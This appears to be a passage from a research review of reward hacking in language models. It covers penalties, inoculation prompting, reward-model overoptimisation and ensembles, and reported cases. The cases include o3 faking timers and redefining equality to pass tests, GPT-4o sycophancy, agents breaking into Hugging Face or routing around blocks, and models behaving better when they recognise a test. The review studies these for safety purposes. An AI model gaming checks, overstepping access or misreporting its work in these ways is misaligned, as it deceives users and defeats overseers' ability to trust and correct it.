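Penalties act on hacks that a model already produces, so it matters where the hacks come from. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target and writes the expression into a program file. A second file contains the test, and the training reward is 1 if the test passes. The model can earn this reward by editing the test or changing the target, whereas the true reward checks the expression against the original problem.

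Of eight models trained directly on this reward, only two learned to hack. The researchers then added a common first step for the other models, training them to imitate solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were cheats. Several models that had not hacked before then learned to do so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking more than 96% of the time.

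Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on that model, including a penalty p that reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A simple file comparison detected hacks reliably, because every hack in this environment requires changing a file.

| Remedy | Hacking during training | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to edit the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
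| Milder instruction | Below 20% | Settled near 0.4 |
| Penalty | Below 20%, lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept rising |
| Inoculation prompting | Nearly none once the prompt was removed | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| No cheats in the starting data | Near zero | Reached about 0.78, the highest |

Even with the largest penalty, a detected hack still received a reward of 0.25, while an honest attempt that failed received 0. Honest attempts have a higher average reward than detected hacks only when their success rate is above 1 − p, which is 75% for the smallest penalty, 50% for the middle one and 25% for the largest. A model that solves 78% of the problems exceeds all three thresholds, which may be why such mild penalties worked. The penalties might be much less effective on problems the model rarely solves.

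The penalties also had some effect on other programming tasks. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitor judged to be hacks fell as the penalty increased, from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a set of LeetCode problems.

The most informative comparison for testing the final-score explanation changed the starting data. Removing about 190 cheating examples reduced hacking from nearly every answer to almost none, although the reward, its timing and its loophole stayed the same. An exploitable final score was therefore not enough to produce hacking in these models. Judging by outcomes did contribute earlier, because the cheating examples had entered the starting data by passing the test. Khalifa and colleagues removed them by checking the same finished answers more accurately, which they had to do only once.

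### Giving permission to hack

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompt instead of adding a penalty. In the prompt, developers tell the model to exploit loopholes or describe doing so as acceptable. They remove that prompt after training, hoping the model has learned to hack only when told to.

Inoculation does not reliably stop hacking itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked between 23% and 45% of the time on average under four system prompts. Without any remedy, the rate was about 50% under the training prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also describes the protection as partial, but notes that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

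Learning to hack rewards can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model hints about reward hacks and trained it in real programming environments where the hacks worked. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model went on to cooperate with imagined criminals, hide its goals and sabotage safety research, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks.

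Penalising hacks prevented much of this wider misbehaviour when the detector identified hacks without error. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to hack, also prevented it, although the model went on hacking. Prompts that strictly warned against hacking made the wider misbehaviour worse. The researchers propose that a model that hacks despite a warning learns to associate hacking with other forbidden behaviour, and that permission breaks this association.

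If that is right, an imperfect penalty could do harm beyond letting some hacks through, because those hacks would also violate a known rule. This is only a possibility, since a warning in a prompt and a deduction from the reward affect training differently.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions could not pass. Models that learned to hack became more willing to do things such as frame a colleague or use blackmail against a planned monitoring system. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed did not, and inoculated models scored about as well as those that never learned to hack. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

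Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than hacking models trained without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

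## Experiments with learned reward models and ensembles

Developers use reward models for work that no program can easily check, such as summaries and advice. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a language model on the reward model's scores. Like most rewards for language models, the score usually comes once, for the finished answer. It is only an estimate, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors.

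### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)])).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

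The comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much. The difference between the learned score and the true reward can therefore grow without limit, even when the training loss is as low as possible (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*).

The comparisons also cover only the kinds of answers that people saw. If the longer answer was always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A language model trained on its scores will then write answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. The score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

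### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation requires a true reward, and asking people to rate every answer during training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

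They optimised with two methods, ordinary reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the language model, so there is no late reward and no credit to assign to individual steps. Selecting strongly on a flawed score is therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, regardless of when a reward arrives.

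Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the new policy than under the original one, and average this over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

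reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 throughout.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Gold gain, β = 0.2 | Gold gain, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
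| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 | 2.30 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

β fell smoothly as the number of parameters in the proxy model grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while using four times as much data clearly improved the result. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. The gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

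Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of true reward on average. The noise slows the gain in true reward but doesn't reverse it.

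This suggests collecting new comparisons as the answers change. By their formula, splitting a training run into k rounds and retraining the reward model before each one would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, four rounds would raise the gain from 5.4 to 8.2. This prediction assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

This design can't capture errors in the labels themselves, because the gold model that supplies them is correct by definition. If human labelers prefer answers that only look good, their labels will differ from what they really want.

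### How far more comparisons go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most favourable case, p = 1, the data limit the gain to 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%. The formula also implies that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and that going further risks overoptimisation.

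Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score achievable with each proxy rose with √(log M) about as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. But log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish sharply but does not clearly establish the square-root form. The experiment used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing answers, and did not train a policy.

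### What a KL penalty can and can't limit

Developers usually train a language model to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy that training starts from and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score, and the penalty only raised the proxy score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

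The mathematics shows why the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

Suppose a worthless answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and the reward model scores it 10 points above all other answers. With λ = 1, its probability rises to about 2%. If the error is 20 points, or if λ is halved, the probability rises to 99.8%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss from using a proxy depends exponentially on its error divided by λ.

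Their formula describes perfect optimisation. In their experiments on summaries and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit, while three common training algorithms fell well short of it. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

The penalty can fail completely if very large errors are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², and errors are unrelated to true quality. A policy could behave exactly like the reference policy most of the time and occasionally give an answer with an enormous error:

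| Minimum error in the unusual answers | How often the policy gives them | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.018 |

Each of these policies raises the average proxy score by more than 10 points, but none improves the true reward. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors grow, so no choice of λ rules them out. The χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use instead is about 100 in every row. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points from errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

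Kwa and colleagues also examined existing open reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. Their theorem therefore probably doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, though it does show a limit on what a KL penalty can guarantee.

A bounded reward prevents extreme scores. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract a reference answer's score from the new answer's score and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference into an estimated probability that the new answer beats the reference. This probability is the reward. A lead of 2 points gives a reward of 0.88, a lead of 5 points gives 0.993, and no lead gives more than 1. Once an answer is clearly ahead, raising its score further barely increases the reward. Fu and colleagues report that training with this reward resisted hacking through two passes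 over the data.

Despite the title, this method isn't potential-based shaping, and it can change which policy is best. But it preserves the order of individual answers to a prompt. If the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, the bounded reward does too, and best-of-n sampling selects the same answer as it would with the original reward.

### Combining several reward models

Ensembles aim to reduce the errors themselves. If n reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to Rₙ, developers can combine them in several ways:

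mean: R̄ = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ

worst case: min Rᵢ

variance-penalised: R̄ − w · (1/n) · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The variance penalty lowers an answer's score when the members disagree, and w sets its strength. An invented example shows how the rules differ:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad, overrated by one member | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
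| Bad, overrated by all members | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. The other rules reject the answer that only one ensemble member overrates, but every rule gives the top rank to the answer that all members overrate.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

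With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when labels were clean and by about 70 to 75% when they were noisy. Optimising the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalised score showed no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, but optimising its mean score still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the gold score. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more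 data.

Disagreement between ensemble members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was apparently producing answers that some members scored too highly.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate or are limiting cases of one formula:

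−λ · log[(1/n) · Σ exp(−Rᵢ/λ)]

The formula gives the mean when λ is very large and the worst case when λ is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the variance penalty with w = 1/(2λ). For the answer that one member overrates, it gives 0.71 at λ = 1. The variance-penalised score of 0.22 is lower than any member's score, which Hahami and colleagues describe as too pessimistic.

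Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as λ, so that developers don't have to tune w separately. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, which would make w 50, or 500 times the 0.1 they used when measuring disagreement. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments, so it is unclear whether their default works. They calculate that a variance estimate from only five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71%.

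### Errors that every member shares

The reward models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles had all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*, mostly with human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each network five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

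The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, other models from the same pretrained network tended to rate its choice highly, while models from different networks rated it significantly lower. Two models from different networks disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time, for both summaries and conversations. Training a policy on one model's scores increased the disagreement.

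Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training, and both did better than single models. But some hacks worked on every member. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues trace these failures to error patterns that all the members shared.

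The difference in data may explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, but human raters can share a habit, such as favouring confident or detailed answers, and every reward model trained on their choices may learn it. In the gold-model design, a hack that also raises the gold score counts as an improvement.

The two studies also disagree about the worst-case rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the rule does badly when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar, because it uses only the lowest score.

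Running several reward models on every answer also takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. But the averaged network gives only one score, so developers can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared WARM and the three ensemble rules with their own method, which trains several specialised parts inside one reward model and then merges them. With a single reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. The merged models generally had higher gold scores than WARM and the ensembles, although their scores also declined after peaking. The comparison has two weaknesses. The single reward model was right on only 44.6% of one set of human comparisons, which is worse than guessing.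 The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so errors in those data could affect both training and measurement.

### How much averaging can remove

A standard formula shows why shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of n members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, then the error of their mean has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

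| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 90% |

At ρ = 0.5, five members leave 60% of a single model's error variance, and no number of members can leave less than half.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same limit as an effective number of independent members, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between them. In one of its tests, four models used as judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

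They also calculate how searching through more answers increases the remaining error. If a program picks the highest-scoring of K answers, and the ensemble's errors are light-tailed with mean zero and variance v, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average. If a single reward model is acceptable for choosing among 100 answers, then by this bound five members with ρ = 0.5 would be equally acceptable for about 2,150, and an infinitely large ensemble with the same ρ for 10,000. An ensemble therefore lets developers optimise further before errors reach a given size, but the errors still grow with further search.

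Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training. They treat each reward model as a random draw from the same training process. As more models are averaged, the trained policy's true reward approaches the level it would reach with the average of all possible models. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so halving the bound takes four times as many models. If the errors cancel out across all possible models, the policy ends up as good as one trained on the true reward. A shared bias does not average out, so adding models only makes it more certain that the policy will end up as good as one trained on the biased reward.

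Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal a bias they all share. If five judges each give an answer 2 points, the answer may deserve 2, or it may deserve 0 and all five may overrate it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

Developers therefore need an outside check on quality, but random noise in that check affects every judge's apparent error equally, so it looks just like a shared bias. Two checks with unrelated errors would solve this in theory. But when Afrin and Shihab tried two separate judge models as checks, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the models tended to disagree about which open-ended answers were better.

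Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and judges selected one. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge. No other rule for combining the scores was reliably better than the mean. A perfect judge would have selected a correct answer for about 37% of problems. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, which makes small differences between the rules hard to detect.

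### Can caution backfire?

KL penalties and cautious ensembles are both based on the assumption that staying close to familiar answers is safer. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case in which more caution early in training was followed by more hacking later. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each version used a different value of the setting that controls how closely the model stays to its reference policy. They then trained each version further on the mean score of three reward models, while measuring how often it solved school mathematics problems.

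Their measure of damage adds up how far the proxy reward exceeded true performance, with each taken relative to its starting value. It was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious. They propose that cautious training makes a model's answers less varied, which makes errors in the reward models easier to exploit.

The evidence is weak. The experiment tested only three caution settings and one family of models. The gap between the two rewards was negative for most of training, and in one run it reached about −3 million, possibly because the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero. The variety of the model's word choices was almost the same at all three settings, and Sahoo and colleagues' proof implies that it should increase with caution, the opposite of what they propose. Raising the caution setting also strengthened the penalty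 in the later stage, so the experiment changed two things at once. A clearer test would vary caution in the first stage and keep the later penalty fixed.

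## What has been seen in deployed systems

Companies that sell language models train them on several rewards at once and publish few details about those rewards. OpenAI has traced two odd habits of its released models to particular rewards, and both cases involved a reward it had added. The evidence about pass-or-fail scoring comes mostly from evaluators, who see finished models cheat on tests but have to guess what the training rewarded.

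### An extra reward from users' ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

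An invented example shows how an added term can do this while the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The reward is the weighted average:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The order reverses once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, so a designer who tested the new signal at 20% would have seen no problem.

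In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. If that is right, the reward came too early, because users rate an answer immediately, before any harm from months of flattery appears. Uesato and colleagues proposed judging each action by itself as a safeguard, but this works only if the judge can recognise a bad action, and a user who enjoys flattery may not.

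OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one probably shared a weakness with the new reward.

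After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when user trials looked good. However, its explanation is an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports no training run that left out only the user ratings.

### A reward for being nerdy

The second case is less serious and better documented. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

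OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which was meant to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of this. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

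Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just appeared more often in tasks with higher scores. It can't fully separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. But the designers wanted playfulness, and mentioning goblins was an easy way for the model to produce it.

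OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. During training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Developers also reuse models' outputs as examples for later training, which can pass a habit on. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Similarly, in an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a small share of cheating examples taught models to hack.

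OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex not to mention them. Correcting a reward therefore doesn't undo behavior that earlier models have already passed on to later ones.

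### What METR saw in 2025

Outsiders studying pass-or-fail scoring have mostly had to rely on the behaviour of finished models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, focuses on OpenAI's o3. METR found hacks in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Hacks were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of about 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

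In one example, METR asked o3 for a fast program to run on a graphics processor. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. It also interfered with the timer so that its run seemed almost instant. In another example, o3 redefined "equal" so that the comparison with the correct answer always succeeded.

METR offers several possible reasons for the gap between the two collections. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model. Detection differed too, because METR inspected every run by hand on the RE-Bench tasks where it had found hacks among the top scores, but relied on another language model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST.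 When METR tried both methods on runs from an older Claude model, both caught the same two hacks, the flagging model alone caught two more, and checking high scores alone caught one. METR says its counts may be far too low.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this. After o3 had planned one of its hacks, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and o3 said no every time. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt for one task and recorded how often o3's first response included a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

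| Added instruction | Responses with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR ran each version only 20 times, and hacking occurred in 19 runs in the highest row and 14 in the lowest. The instructions clearly didn't stop the hacking, but these are too few runs to tell which of them helped slightly or made it worse.

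The models earn no reward in METR's tests. METR infers that they learned to cheat during training, in environments that probably resembled its tests, and still cheat when tested. The results are indirect evidence that some training environments had exploitable checks, but they don't show whether those environments gave one score at the end or several along the way.

METR recommends using a detector to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them, rather than penalising the model for each hack the detector catches. It warns that such penalties would favour hacks the detector misses, which later happened in many of Wong and colleagues' runs.

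### Reports from 2026

Evaluators and companies have since reported cheating by many newer models, and Rogero collects several of these reports. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.4 broke the rules or took unintended shortcuts most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview did so least often, in 7.8%.

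One report in Rogero's review describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix problems in real software. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A better test of the final product would not catch this hack, because a copied fix can work. To exclude it, a developer has to watch how the model works or cut off access to the answers. The argument that final-score rewards cause hacking is strongest here, because the result is sound and the fault is in the method. But a single final score could still account for the method if it were given after a review of the whole attempt.

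Cutting off an agent's access to a website can be difficult. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the ways its agents could reach GitHub, a site that stores software projects, the agents tried other commands to reach it.

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing its answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats. The agents were therefore partly looking for a weakness in the scoring.

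For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system, at first to exchange messages. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July, fixed the flaws the models had used and continued training. Rogero argues that training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. The exploits could have earned reward, but outsiders can't tell how much training reinforced them without seeing the rewards from those runs.

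Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research organisation, of recorded programming sessions in which AI agents often exaggerated their success to users or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy. The complaints are unverified and cover only behaviour that people noticed. People may take months to notice that a program passes its tests by a trick, whereas they can easily notice flattery.

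### Twenty models on the same test

Different reports count different things, so their percentages aren't comparable with one another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the results are:

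| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking of the best models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

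Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent crosses a boundary it should have respected, even if it doesn't exploit a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of the cheating in the table may therefore be carelessness, which a better reward for the main task might not fix. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

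The cheating rates of two Gemini models in the table differ by more than 50 percentage points, so rates can vary widely even among one developer's models. All of these developers presumably use pass-or-fail rewards for some programming tasks. If so, such rewards can't by themselves explain why some models cheat on more than half of their runs and others on fewer than one in a hundred.

### The same model in different conditions

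A low rate can also mean that a model behaves well when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested this by adding one line to the start of a prompt. The line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
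| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 recognised every Gray Swan scenario as a test and always reacted this strongly, its 4.1% would correspond to about 20% elsewhere. Both assumptions are guesses. The experiment used a single environment designed to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

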